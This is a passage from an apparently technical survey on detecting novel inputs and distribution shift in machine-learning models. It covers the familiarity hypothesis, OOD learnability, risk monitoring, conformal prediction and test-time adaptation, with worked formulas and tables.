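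The fault seems to lie in the features rather than the detectors. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods*, Diers and Pigorsch (2022) applied an isolation forest to the softmax probabilities and reported better detection than with specialised methods. However, their novel images came from different data sets than the training images, which may make them easier to spot than new classes from the same data set.

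Garrepalli had expected classifiers to learn poor features for detecting novel classes, because telling 80 classes apart takes only seven bits of information and training encourages the network to discard the rest. To measure how much useful information remained, he trained an *oracle*, a detector that learns from labelled examples of both the known and the novel classes. A real detector has no labelled examples of the novel classes. Using the same features, the oracle reached 0.80, so a better anomaly score might have recovered some of the missing accuracy. But the oracle reached only 0.82 even when the network itself had trained on all 100 classes, which suggests that much of the limit came from the network design or the tiny images.

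### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, proposed an explanation for why the maximum logit works. A network learns features that respond to patterns useful for recognising the known classes. A novel object contains fewer of those patterns, so fewer features respond and every logit is lower. On this account, the network detects novel objects only by the absence of familiar features.

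The account also explains why outlier detectors fail. In a network trained on six classes of CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes, images from known classes strongly activated about ten features on average, while images from new classes strongly activated about six. Training had pulled the known classes outwards into separate clusters, but most images from new classes stayed near the centre and so were not outliers.

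The missing activity might have come from unusual backgrounds instead of the objects. Dietterich and Guyer checked this by blurring. They trained a network on eight kinds of object, such as dogs and trains, and held out seven others, such as cats and buses. The experiment then went as follows:

1. Take a photograph of a known object whose outline people have marked.
2. Replace the object with a heavily blurred copy and leave the background sharp.
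3. Record which features change. A feature that weakens must have been responding to something on the object.
4. For each photograph of a novel object, work out how much each feature lowers the maximum logit compared with its average for the predicted class.

In the novel photograph with the lowest maximum logit, the features that responded to blurring lowered that logit by 7.53 in total. Of this, 6.23 came from features that normally raise the logit and weaken when the object is blurred. Across all 857 novel photographs, these features accounted for nearly all the variation in the score. The blurring left each object's outline intact, so the experiment could have missed features that respond only to shape.

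As a result, additions to a familiar object go unnoticed. In Dietterich's example, an elephant with wings still passes as an elephant, because its head and body activate the usual features and the wings don't affect the elephant classifier. A photograph of a known object beside an unknown one probably passes for the same reason, unless the system first separates the objects and scores each one.

The opposite error occurs when something hides a familiar object. Dietterich and Guyer predicted that this would cause false alarms, and when they blurred the known objects in the test images, the AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.54. They also predicted that the maximum logit, which considers only the features relevant to each class, would do better than the Mahalanobis distance, which uses all of them:

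| Data set | Known / novel classes | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 / 4 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 / 10 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| ImageNette | 6 / 4 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet, easier novel classes | 1,000 / 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| ImageNet, harder novel classes | 1,000 / 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.52 |

A third prediction was that training on extra classes would help by supplying more features. Adding 80 classes to the ten known ones in CIFAR-100 raised the AUROC of the maximum logit from 0.76 to 0.89, although the extra classes were not used in the scoring. All three predictions came true, but the third is weak evidence for the hypothesis because extra data would help under almost any explanation, and the blurring experiment is more direct evidence.

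If detection relies on the absence of familiar features, it should be worst for novel things that resemble known ones. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for a network's tendency to mistake such things for known classes with high confidence. An average AUROC can hide these failures. *GHOST*, which proposes a detector with a separate statistical model for each class, reports that performance can vary widely from class to class.

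### Do these methods measure the right thing?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better scores will not solve the problem. A distance score measures whether an input's features are unusual, and a confidence score measures whether the classifier is unsure which known label to give. Neither measures whether the input came from the training distribution.

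A simple example is a network trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. Training had not required it to learn features that separate dogs from cats, and when it was shown dogs, their features overlapped almost completely with those of cats. The Mahalanobis distance distinguished dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely above chance.

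To find out whether larger networks have the same trouble, Li and colleagues took four networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and gave each an oracle like Garrepalli's. Each oracle was a linear classifier trained on the features of both familiar and novel images. Even the oracle could not separate the two groups cleanly when the novel images were harder. Li and colleagues call its shortfall from a perfect AUROC irreducible. The shortfall was still over 5% for the largest network they later tested, which was trained on internet-scale data. "Irreducible" is too strong, because a nonlinear detector might separate features that a linear one cannot, but a real detector also lacks the oracle's labelled novel examples.

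A second error can arise even when the features contain the necessary information. Suppose a network has 100 independent features, each with standard deviation 1, and novel inputs differ from familiar ones by an average of 3 in only one feature. A distance based on that feature alone has an AUROC of 0.97. A distance based on all 100 has an AUROC of about 0.67, because random variation in the other 99 obscures the difference.

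Li and colleagues measured this effect by using the novel images to choose a small set of feature combinations for the Mahalanobis distance. This raised the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. For one network, however, the combinations that worked best for one set of novel images made detection worse on two others. A designer who does not know which novel inputs will appear therefore cannot know which features to keep.

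Confidence scores can also be low for familiar inputs and high for novel ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects and have more than one correct label, so a classifier reasonably assigns them low confidence even though they resemble its training data. Confidence scores separated these photographs from novel ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A small network trained on cars and trucks classified photographs of dogs as trucks with high confidence.

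### Attempted repairs

Designers can train a classifier with an extra class for unfamiliar things. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It then rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but had trouble rejecting hamsters and mice. *Outlier exposure*, a related method, trains the classifier to give low-confidence predictions for a large collection of irrelevant images. This improved detection on most of their tests, but lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points on familiar classes photographed or processed differently from the training images.

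Another idea is to model the density $p(x)$ of the training data and reject inputs where it is low. But the best ranking depends on how common an input is among novel inputs relative to familiar ones, and $p(x)$ describes only the familiar ones. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and novel ones a normal distribution with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. Ranking by the true density of the familiar inputs gives an AUROC of 0.86. Treating larger values as more likely to be novel gives 0.92, but choosing that rule requires knowing where the novel inputs lie.

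Larger networks help. When Li and colleagues set the maximum-logit threshold to accept 95% of familiar images, ResNet-50, a standard network, also accepted 80% of the images in their hardest novel set, while the largest network tested accepted 45%.

### Catching likely mistakes instead

A defender of these scores can reply that users need to know whether the classifier's answer is likely to be wrong, not where the input came from, and that low-confidence answers often are wrong. On this view, it is sensible to flag a photograph with several correct labels, because the classifier may well pick one the user did not want.

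The reply is partly right, because rejecting doubtful images in the stonefly experiment did remove some mistakes among the known groups. But every accepted novel input is also a mistake, since the right answer is not one of the classes the classifier can choose. Across 14 networks and three sets of novel images, Li and colleagues found that a threshold on the maximum softmax probability that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 66.5% of novel ones. A mistake detector would have missed the dogs accepted as trucks as easily as a novelty detector would.

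Confidence scores are therefore more useful against model errors, such as confusion between two similar species, than against unmodelled phenomena. A designer who uses them to catch likely mistakes should test them on both, because good results on known classes are weak evidence of how well the scores will work on new ones.

### When most alarms are false

AUROC does not depend on how common novel inputs are, but the usefulness of an alarm does. If a fraction $\pi$ of inputs is novel, and the detector flags a fraction $d$ of the novel inputs and $f$ of the familiar ones, the share of alarms that are real is

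$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

Dietterich gave a sobering example in his address. He trained an isolation forest on descriptions of the letters A and B and tested whether it could recognise the other 24 letters as new. To miss fewer than 5% of the new letters, it had to reject half of the As and Bs. With $d = 0.95$ and $f = 0.5$, 10,000 inputs would give these results:

| Share of novel inputs | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
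|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 2,500 | 66% |
| 10% | 950 | 4,500 | 17% |
| 1% | 95 | 4,950 | 1.9% |

Benchmarks such as Garrepalli's often contain as many novel inputs as familiar ones, as in the first row. Real use may be closer to the last row. In the Finnish lake survey, only 0.4% of the test specimens came from new groups, and at that rate fewer than 1% of this detector's alarms would be real. If 1% of inputs were novel and the detector caught 95% of them, it could flag at most about 1% of the familiar inputs for half of its alarms to be real.

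### Open-category detection with a guarantee

A designer can set the threshold to control the false-alarm rate by looking at the scores of familiar examples, but controlling the rate of missed novelties seems to require examples of things nobody has seen. Liu and colleagues, whose work on new categories began with the insect survey, avoid this need by using both a clean training set and a second set of unlabelled data from the field, in which a fraction $\alpha$ of the examples is novel.

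Let $F_0(u)$, $F_a(u)$ and $F_m(u)$ be the shares of familiar, novel and mixed examples with anomaly scores of at most $u$. The mixed data consist of the other two, so

$$F_m(u) = (1-\alpha)F_0(u) + \alpha F_a(u), \qquad F_a(u) = \frac{F_m(u) - (1-\alpha)F_0(u)}{\alpha}$$

The designer can measure $F_0$ and $F_m$, calculate $F_a$ from them, and choose the highest threshold at which $F_a$ is no more than $q$, the share of novel examples that may be missed. For example, suppose 20% of the field data is novel, and 90% of the clean examples and 73% of the field examples score at most $u$. Then $F_a(u) = (0.73 - 0.8 \times 0.9)/0.2 = 0.05$, so a threshold at $u$ misses 5% of the novel examples and rejects 10% of the familiar ones.

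Division by $\alpha$ makes the method hungry for data. In the example, an error of 0.01 in $F_m$ changes the estimated miss rate by 0.05. If only 1% of the data were novel, the same error would change it by 1, which makes the estimate worthless. Liu and colleagues proved that the true miss rate is at most $q + \varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if each of the two sets has more than

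$$n = \frac12 \ln\!\left(\frac{2}{1-\sqrt{1-\delta}}\right) \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2} \left(\frac{2-\alpha}{\alpha}\right)^2$$

examples. For $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, this is about 71,000 when 20% of the field data is novel and about 35 million when 1% is.

The formula overstates how many examples the method needs. In simulations with a target of catching 98% of novel examples, the method caught 71% on average when 1% of the mixed data was novel and each set had 100 examples, and 93% when each set had 10,000. When half the mixed data was novel, 100 examples in each set were enough to catch 97%. On six standard data sets with a target of 95%, the method rejected between 3.6% and 26.9% of familiar examples, depending on the data set and on $\alpha$.

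The guarantee holds however bad the anomaly score is, but a worse score means rejecting more inputs that aren't novel. If the score carried no information, catching 95% of novel inputs would require rejecting about 95% of all inputs. The guarantee also depends on two assumptions about the novel inputs.

The designer must know $\alpha$ or an upper limit on it. In the talk *(Some) Steps Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2021), Dietterich explained that data alone cannot determine $\alpha$ in general. A field sample with a few very strange novel objects could produce the same scores as one with many novel objects that mostly look familiar. He and his colleagues could estimate a probable lower limit on $\alpha$, but the guarantee needs an upper limit. Overestimating $\alpha$ is safe but raises the false-alarm rate, which rose by 1 to 34 percentage points when Liu and colleagues overstated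 $\alpha$ by one point or less.

Future novelties must also come from the same distribution as those in the field sample, though their share may change. This assumption is reasonable for leaves and unlisted insects that turn up in every net, but it fails for an invention that first appears on the roads next year or for an opponent who designs inputs to get past the detector.

### What no detector can do

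Without a field sample, the theory is more discouraging. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved that no method trained only on familiar data can approach the best possible detector, as its data grow, for every combination of familiar and novel distributions, because the two may overlap.

Suppose familiar inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 2. Novel inputs might be spread evenly between 0 and 1, or between 1 and 2, and the training data look the same either way. A detector that flags numbers below 1 as novel has an AUROC of 0.75 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. Every possible detector averages exactly 0.5 over the two cases, however much familiar data it is trained on, because an equal mixture of the two novel distributions is identical to the familiar one.

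Fang and colleagues found that detection can remain unlearnable even when familiar and novel inputs never overlap. For one common type of neural network, detection is then learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about $10^{7398}$ possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, so finiteness alone helps little in practice. Fang and colleagues also identified favourable cases, including images whose content and style differ clearly from the training images, and concluded that different situations need different detectors.

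Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showed that some of the negative results depend on a strict definition of learning, uniform learnability, which requires one sample size that is enough for every distribution under consideration. If the necessary sample size may depend on the distribution, several of the cases previously shown to be impossible become learnable. For instance, if a gap separates familiar from novel inputs, enough data will reveal the edge of the familiar region to within the width of the gap. But no single sample size is enough for every gap, and a designer who does not know the gap's width cannot tell when to stop collecting data.

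### Language models that decline to answer

Confidence scores can also fail on text. Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model trained on MultiNLI, the three-answer sentence-pair task that Sagawa and colleagues also used. Four confidence scores, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar sentence pairs, also accepted at least 95% of pairs from a collection based on image captions, which is no better than chance. This may do little harm, since the same three answers apply to the caption pairs and the model may still answer correctly.

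A chatbot can also respond "I don't know". The novelty of a question is a poor guide to when it should, because chatbots are trained on so much text that few questions are wholly unfamiliar, and a question with a false premise can look ordinary. Researchers therefore test directly whether models decline questions they cannot answer.

AbstentionBench, published in 2025 by researchers at Meta and elsewhere, uses 20 data sets to test whether models decline to answer questions with unknown answers, false premises or missing information. Among the 20 models tested, larger ones were hardly better at declining than smaller ones, and extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24% worse at it on average.

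Figures that OpenAI published in September 2025 show that models can differ greatly in how often they decline to answer. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, its o4-mini model declined 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. A ranking by correct answers alone would put o4-mini first, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Later models may behave differently.

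A test can discourage guessing by charging for errors. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one costs $c$ points and declining earns nothing, then answering pays only when the probability $p$ of being right satisfies

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

A model should always guess when wrong answers carry no penalty, but if each one loses three points, it should answer only when its probability $p$ of being right is above 75%. This rule works only if the model estimates $p$ accurately, and a model that is confidently wrong will still answer.

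## Noticing that the data have changed, and adapting

An odd input may be a rare case from the training distribution or the first sign that the distribution has changed, and we often can't tell which from its anomaly score. A stream of inputs gives better evidence. Suppose a change raises the average anomaly score by half a standard deviation. If the scores are normally distributed, a new input scores higher than an old one only 64% of the time. But the averages of 100 old and 100 new scores differ by about 3.5 standard errors, a gap that would rarely arise by chance.

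Dietterich describes the usual way to detect a change, which is to compare the latest $k$ inputs with the $k$ before them, and notes that it raises the alarm about $k$ steps late. With $k = 200$ and an error rate that rises from 5% to 20%, the system makes about 30 extra mistakes before the alarm. A smaller window shortens the delay but misses more small changes.

### Comparing two windows

A *two-sample test* checks whether two sets of data could plausibly have come from the same distribution. For a single measurement, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the cumulative shares:

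$$Z = \max_z |F_{\text{old}}(z) - F_{\text{new}}(z)|$$

where $F(z)$ is the share of a window's values that are at most $z$. With two windows of size $k$ and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the test raises an alarm when $Z$ exceeds about $1.36\sqrt{2/k}$. That is 0.19 for $k=100$ and 0.06 for $k=1{,}000$. For normal measurements, gaps of this size correspond to shifts in the mean of about 0.49 and 0.15 standard deviations.

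Images contain thousands of measurements. One option is the *maximum mean discrepancy*, which uses a similarity function $\kappa$ that is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[\kappa(x,\tilde x)] + \mathbb{E}[\kappa(x',\tilde x')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[\kappa(x,x')]$$

Here $x$ and $\tilde x$ come from the old data, and $x'$ and $\tilde x'$ from the new. The result is zero if inputs are as similar across the windows as within them.

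Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared many such tests on small images that they had altered in various ways. The best method overall was simpler. It ran both sets of images through the trained classifier and applied a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to each class's softmax probability. Ten tests give ten chances of a false alarm, so the method divides the permitted 5% by ten and requires a p-value below 0.005 from at least one of them. These are the percentages of changes that it detected:

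| Size of the change | 20 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 54 | 82 | 96 | 100 |
| Medium | 21 | 38 | 66 | 76 |
| Small | 0 | 14 | 40 | 54 |

With enough data, a test also detects harmless changes. Rabanser and colleagues detected a difference between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. The classifier still performed well on the test set.

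Comparing successive windows can also miss a slow drift. If the mean moves by 0.1 standard deviations per window, neighbouring windows look alike, but after ten windows the mean has moved by a full standard deviation. Comparing each window with a fixed sample of the training data avoids this.

### Watching the error rate

A designer who repeats a test every day will eventually get a false alarm. With a 5% chance each time, 20 independent tests produce at least one false alarm with probability 64%. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, offer a test that people can check as often as they like. It ignores the inputs and follows the model's losses, so harmless changes do not set it off:

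1. From labelled examples of the original data, compute an upper bound $U$ on the model's original expected loss.
2. As true labels arrive in use, compute a lower bound $L_t$ on the average expected loss so far.
3. Raise an alarm when $L_t > U + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the increase that the designer will tolerate.

The lower bound has to hold at every step simultaneously. A crude way to achieve this is to divide the permitted error probability $\delta$ among the steps and give step $t$ the share $6\delta/(\pi^2t^2)$, since these shares add up to $\delta$. Hoeffding's inequality then gives the margin

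$$w_t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln\big(\pi^2t^2/(6\delta)\big)}{2t}}$$

With $\delta = 0.05$ and 1,000 labelled cases, the margin is 9.3 percentage points, compared with 3.9 for a single check. Suppose the model's error rate was 5% on 1,000 original examples. Then $U$ is 8.9%, and with a tolerance of 5 points the observed error rate has to reach about 23% before the alarm sounds. Podkopaev and Ramdas use much tighter bounds, which account for the variance of the losses and the overlap between successive checks.

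If the error probabilities of the two bounds add up to $\delta$, the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm is at most $\delta$. The proof assumes independent cases and a loss with known limits, but the distribution may keep changing in any way. The alarm may be slow, because the test tracks the average since monitoring began and a long good record can mask a recent failure. If the error rate jumps from 5% to 30% after 1,000 cases, the average takes another 250 cases to reach 10%. Starting a new test at every step avoids this delay, but makes false alarms inevitable in the long run. The guarantee is then only that the first false alarm takes at least $1/\delta$ steps on average.

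In a test on altered MNIST digits, shifting the digits sideways was the only alteration that consistently harmed the classifier, although it looks like the mildest to a human.

### Changes that leave the inputs alone

A two-sample test on the inputs cannot detect a pure Y|X shift, however large $k$ is, because the inputs in both windows come from the same distribution. On the prankster's street, the change can be detected only from the outcomes, but it can be detected quickly. If the car normally fails to start 2.1% of the time, the chance of five or more failures in ten mornings is about one in a million.

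Fresh labels are often expensive, so researchers have tried to build monitors that do without them. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) proposed one, and *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) proposed another, which replaces the true loss with the classifier's uncertainty, $1 - \max_k p_k$. The second monitor's limit on false alarms rests on the assumption that good predictions which look uncertain are no more common in use than in the original data, after allowing for bad predictions that look certain.

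Even when that assumption holds, the guarantee covers only false alarms, and the monitor can miss a change entirely. If the correct answers change but the inputs do not, a fixed classifier's uncertainty stays the same and the monitor raises no alarm, even if every prediction is now wrong.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true labels with many synthetic ones from another model. With full reliance on the synthetic labels, their estimate of the error rate is

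$$\hat R = \hat R_{\text{synthetic, unlabelled}} + \big(\hat R_{\text{true, labelled}} - \hat R_{\text{synthetic, labelled}}\big)$$

Suppose the synthetic labels imply an error rate of 12% on the unlabelled inputs. On the inputs with true labels, the error rate is 20% by the true labels and 14% by the synthetic ones. Adding the difference as a correction gives an estimate of $12 + (20 - 14) = 18\%$. The correction removes the bias however bad the synthetic labels are, but bad labels make the estimate less precise.

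In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to photographs and gave their monitor one labelled and 15 unlabelled images per step. The average error rate passed the permitted limit at step 600. Their monitor, which used synthetic labels as well as true ones, raised an alarm at about step 760, modestly earlier than one that used only the true labels, which did so at about step 800. Schirmer and colleagues' label-free monitor raised no alarm during the experiment, although they had reported reliable detection in their own tests. Even the earliest alarm came about 2,560 images after the error rate passed the limit, with a permitted false-alarm probability of 25%.

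### Reweighting the old data

Under covariate shift, the old labels are still correct, and the only trouble is that the training data contain the wrong mixture of cases. *Importance weighting* corrects the mixture. For training density $p(x)$ and new density $q(x)$,

$$\mathbb{E}_q[L] = \mathbb{E}_p[w(x)\,L], \qquad w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

Suppose two groups make up 90% and 10% of the training data but 50% each of the data in use, and a model's error rates on them are 5% and 30%, respectively.

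| | Common group | Rare group | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in training | 90% | 10% | |
| Share in use | 50% | 50% | |
| Weight | 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 | 0.5/0.1 = 5 | |
| Error rate | 5% | 30% | 7.5% in training, 17.5% in use |

The weighted average loss on the old data gives the 17.5% without any new labels. To lower that figure, the designer retrains the model on the weighted loss. In practice, the weights have to be estimated from data. One common method trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier assigns probability $c$ to an input being new, that input's weight is $c/(1-c)$. For the rare group, $c$ should be about 0.83, which gives a weight of 5.

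Unequal weights waste data, because a few examples dominate the average. The *effective sample size* measures the loss:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In the example this is 36% of the original number, so 1,000 examples count as about 360. If the rare group made up only 1% of the training data, the figure would be 4%. *In-Context Graphical Inference* (2026) reports this figure beside its results as a warning, because methods that rely on the weights may miss their targets when it is low.

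Like other reweighting methods, importance weighting cannot account for inputs that never occurred in training. It also does not detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. If the error rate in the rare group has risen to 50%, the true overall error rate is 27.5%, but the weighted estimate remains 17.5%.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* replaces a single answer with a set of answers that should contain the right one with a chosen probability, $1-\alpha$. For $\alpha = 0.1$ and 99 labelled examples that the classifier did not train on, it works like this:

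1. Give each example the score $R_i = 1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability that the classifier assigned to the right answer.
2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
3. For a new input, include every answer whose score would be at or below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.8, the set contains every answer with a probability of at least 0.2. An input whose possible answers have probabilities 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15 therefore gets a set of two answers.

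The guarantee holds for any classifier, provided the 99 examples and the new case are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally likely. The new score then has the same chance of landing in each of the 100 positions, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest.

Coverage is an average over all inputs, so it can be low for some of them even when the average is high. Suppose coverage is 95% in a common group that makes up 90% of the training data, and 45% in a rare group that makes up the rest. Average coverage is then 90%, but it drops to 70% if the groups become equally common.

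The weighted version, which Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, repairs this for covariate shift. *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025) gives the rule. For a new input $x$, each old score gets the weight

$$p_i = \frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^n w(x_j) + w(x)}$$

and the remaining weight, $w(x)$ divided by the same total, goes to a score of infinity. The threshold is the smallest value at or below which the weights add up to at least $1-\alpha$. With 90 common and 10 rare examples, a new rare input puts $5/105 = 4.8\%$ of the weight at infinity. If the designer asks for 96% coverage, no finite threshold is enough and the set contains every possible answer. That is unhelpful, but it is honest about how little data there is.

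*KMM-CP* (2026) notes that the weighted guarantee is exact when the weights are known, which they seldom are. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, adds that the guarantee is an average over all the calibration samples the designer might have drawn. The designer has only one sample, and its coverage may be below that average. Even without a shift, coverage from 99 calibration examples typically differs from a 90% target by about three percentage points.

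Importance weighting also has no effect when the inputs stay the same. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) studies a model that answers familiar questions differently after an attacker shows it a transcript from its peers. The questions have not changed, so every weight is 1 and coverage is the same as without weighting.

For gradual drift, *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes giving recent scores more weight. The guarantee then weakens by an amount that depends on the drift. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) cites a 2023 bound of this kind. For independent cases and weights fixed in advance, it implies

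$$\text{coverage} \;\ge\; 1 - \alpha - 2\sum_i p_i d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the total variation distance between the distributions of old case $i$ and the new case. If the distribution moves by 0.0005 per step, using the last 100 cases equally costs at most about 5 points of coverage. Using the last 1,000 could cost 50. Nobody usually knows the speed of the drift, so the bound explains why recent data help better than it tells a designer how many to keep.

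Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed an *adaptive* version in 2021 that learns from its own misses. Let $m_t$ be 1 if the set at step $t$ missed the right answer and 0 if it did not. The next set uses the level

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - m_t)$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, a miss lowers the level by 0.009, which makes the next set larger, and a success raises it by 0.001. Over $T$ steps, the share of misses differs from $\alpha$ by at most $(\max\{\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1\}+\gamma)/(\gamma T)$. Starting from $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, this bound is 9.1 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 0.9 after 10,000.

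This holds for any sequence of data, even one that an opponent has chosen, so it also holds under Y|X shifts. But an average over time guarantees little, because a method that listed every possible answer nine times out of ten and no answer the tenth time would also meet the target.

| Version | What it still promises | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Coverage of at least $1-\alpha$, averaged over inputs and calibration samples | Exchangeable data |
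| Importance-weighted | The same average under the new inputs | Pure covariate shift, exact weights, and no inputs of a kind absent from the calibration data |
| Recency-weighted | $1-\alpha$ minus a penalty for drift | Slow drift, if the promise is to be worth much |
| Adaptive | A share of misses that approaches $\alpha$ over a long run | The right answer after every prediction |

### Adapting without labels

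*Test-time adaptation* changes the model while it is in use, using only unlabelled inputs. A well-known method, Tent, computes the classifier's probabilities for each batch of inputs and adjusts some of the network's weights to reduce the entropy of those probabilities, $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$. A prediction of 60% against 40% has an entropy of 0.67, and one of 90% against 10% has 0.33, so reducing the entropy makes the classifier more confident.

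This often works for a while, because most of the classifier's guesses on mildly altered images are right. *MIRA* (2026) reports 42.7% accuracy for Tent on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs degraded by effects such as noise and blur. Accuracy fell to 39.0% when images arrived in real time and the method had to skip updates it was too slow to make. The same kind of network without adaptation gets about 18%.

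But entropy falls just as much when the classifier becomes more confident in a wrong answer. The adjusted network then makes the next guesses, so errors build up. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) describes how the network ends up assigning every input to a few classes.

Many methods try to prevent this by having a slower-moving copy of the network, the *teacher*, guide the one that adapts, the *student*. After each step the teacher's weights become

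$$\theta^{\text{teacher}}_n = \beta\,\theta^{\text{teacher}}_{n-1} + (1-\beta)\,\theta^{\text{student}}_n$$

Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, point out that this only delays the collapse. After $n$ steps, the original network's share in the teacher is $\beta^n$. With the usual $\beta = 0.999$, that share is 37% after 1,000 steps and 0.7% after 5,000. By then the teacher consists almost entirely of the student's past states, including their errors.

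Their remedy is to set $\beta = 1$, so the teacher never changes. They tested it on five long streams, four of which repeated a standard test 20 times. These are average accuracies, in per cent, with ten images per batch:

| Method | Moving teacher | Frozen teacher |
|---|---|---|
| AdaContrast | 26.0 | 48.8 |
| RoTTA | 39.3 | 46.7 |
| CoTTA | 16.9 | 42.1 |
| PETAL | 31.5 | 40.8 |

The network without any adaptation averaged 36.4%, and Tent 14.5%. Freezing the teacher therefore rescued all four methods. But a network that learns nothing, and only recalculates the averages and variances in its normalisation layers for each batch, scored 42.1%, as much as CoTTA with a frozen teacher and more than PETAL.

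Freezing the teacher also limits how well the student can adapt. With 64 images per batch, it cut CoTTA's accuracy on the long ImageNet-C stream from 52.8% to 35.4%. Sójka and colleagues suspect that the moving teacher would eventually collapse on this stream too, since CoTTA with an even slower teacher did well across 20 repetitions but fell far behind across 100. A designer may therefore learn little from a week of testing about how a method will behave in its second year.

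The other remedy is to restore the original network, which an existing method, RDumb, does at fixed intervals. Lim and colleagues instead restore it when the predictions become more concentrated on a few classes than they were recently, and they restore only the layers nearest the output unless the problem is severe. On the hardest version of a benchmark with slowly changing image corruptions, the unadapted network had an accuracy of 1.3% and a method called ROID had 12.5%. Adding fixed resets to ROID raised its accuracy to 15.4%, and adding the new resets raised it to 22.2%. On the easiest version, ROID's accuracy was 49.9% without resets, 49.7% with fixed resets and 51.4% with the new ones, so the timing of resets matters mainly under severe corruption. Even 22% is too low for most uses, and detecting accuracy this low requires occasional labels.

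### Adapting with a few labels

Most of these benchmarks corrupt the images but keep the correct labels the same. Under Y|X shift, the relationship between inputs and labels changes, so a system needs new labels. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, studied how much a few new labels help. They used US census data to predict income, change of address and public health insurance, training models on one state and testing them on another. This gave 7,650 pairs of states across the three tasks, in which Y|X shift caused most of the loss of accuracy.

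Their method has four steps:

1. Write each person's record as text, in sentences of the form "The [feature name] is [value]".
2. Turn the text into a list of 4,096 numbers, an *embedding*, with a language model.
3. Train a small neural network on embeddings of 20,000 people from the first state.
4. Train it a little further on 32 labelled people from the second state.

The settings were chosen using another 32 labelled people from the second state. A language model was used in the hope that its general knowledge would partly make up for variables missing from the census records.

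Zeng and colleagues counted how often the network beat every method that used the ordinary table, including tree-based programs and DRO. They considered only pairs of states where the best method led the runner-up by more than one percentage point.

| Prediction | Best without step 4 | Best with step 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 85% | 86% |
| Change of address | 78% | 86% |
| Public health insurance | 45% | 56% |

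The extra labels helped most where the relation had changed most. For health insurance, step 4 raised the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false positives, by an average of 1.2 points over all 2,550 pairs and 5.4 points over the 500 pairs with the largest Y|X shifts. With that gain, the network scored 2.2 points higher than XGBoost on those 500 pairs.

The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the network used 64 labels and XGBoost used only the 32 for choosing settings. Zeng and colleagues checked part of this by giving the network all 64 labels for choosing settings and none for further training. Splitting the labels between the two uses was clearly better for change of address and health insurance, but made only a marginal difference for income. Adding Wikipedia text about each state's economy helped in some tasks and hurt in others. The labels helped more reliably,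 and collecting 64 of them costs little in a census, though it would cost more if an expert had to produce each label using a microscope.

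## Causal and invariant predictors

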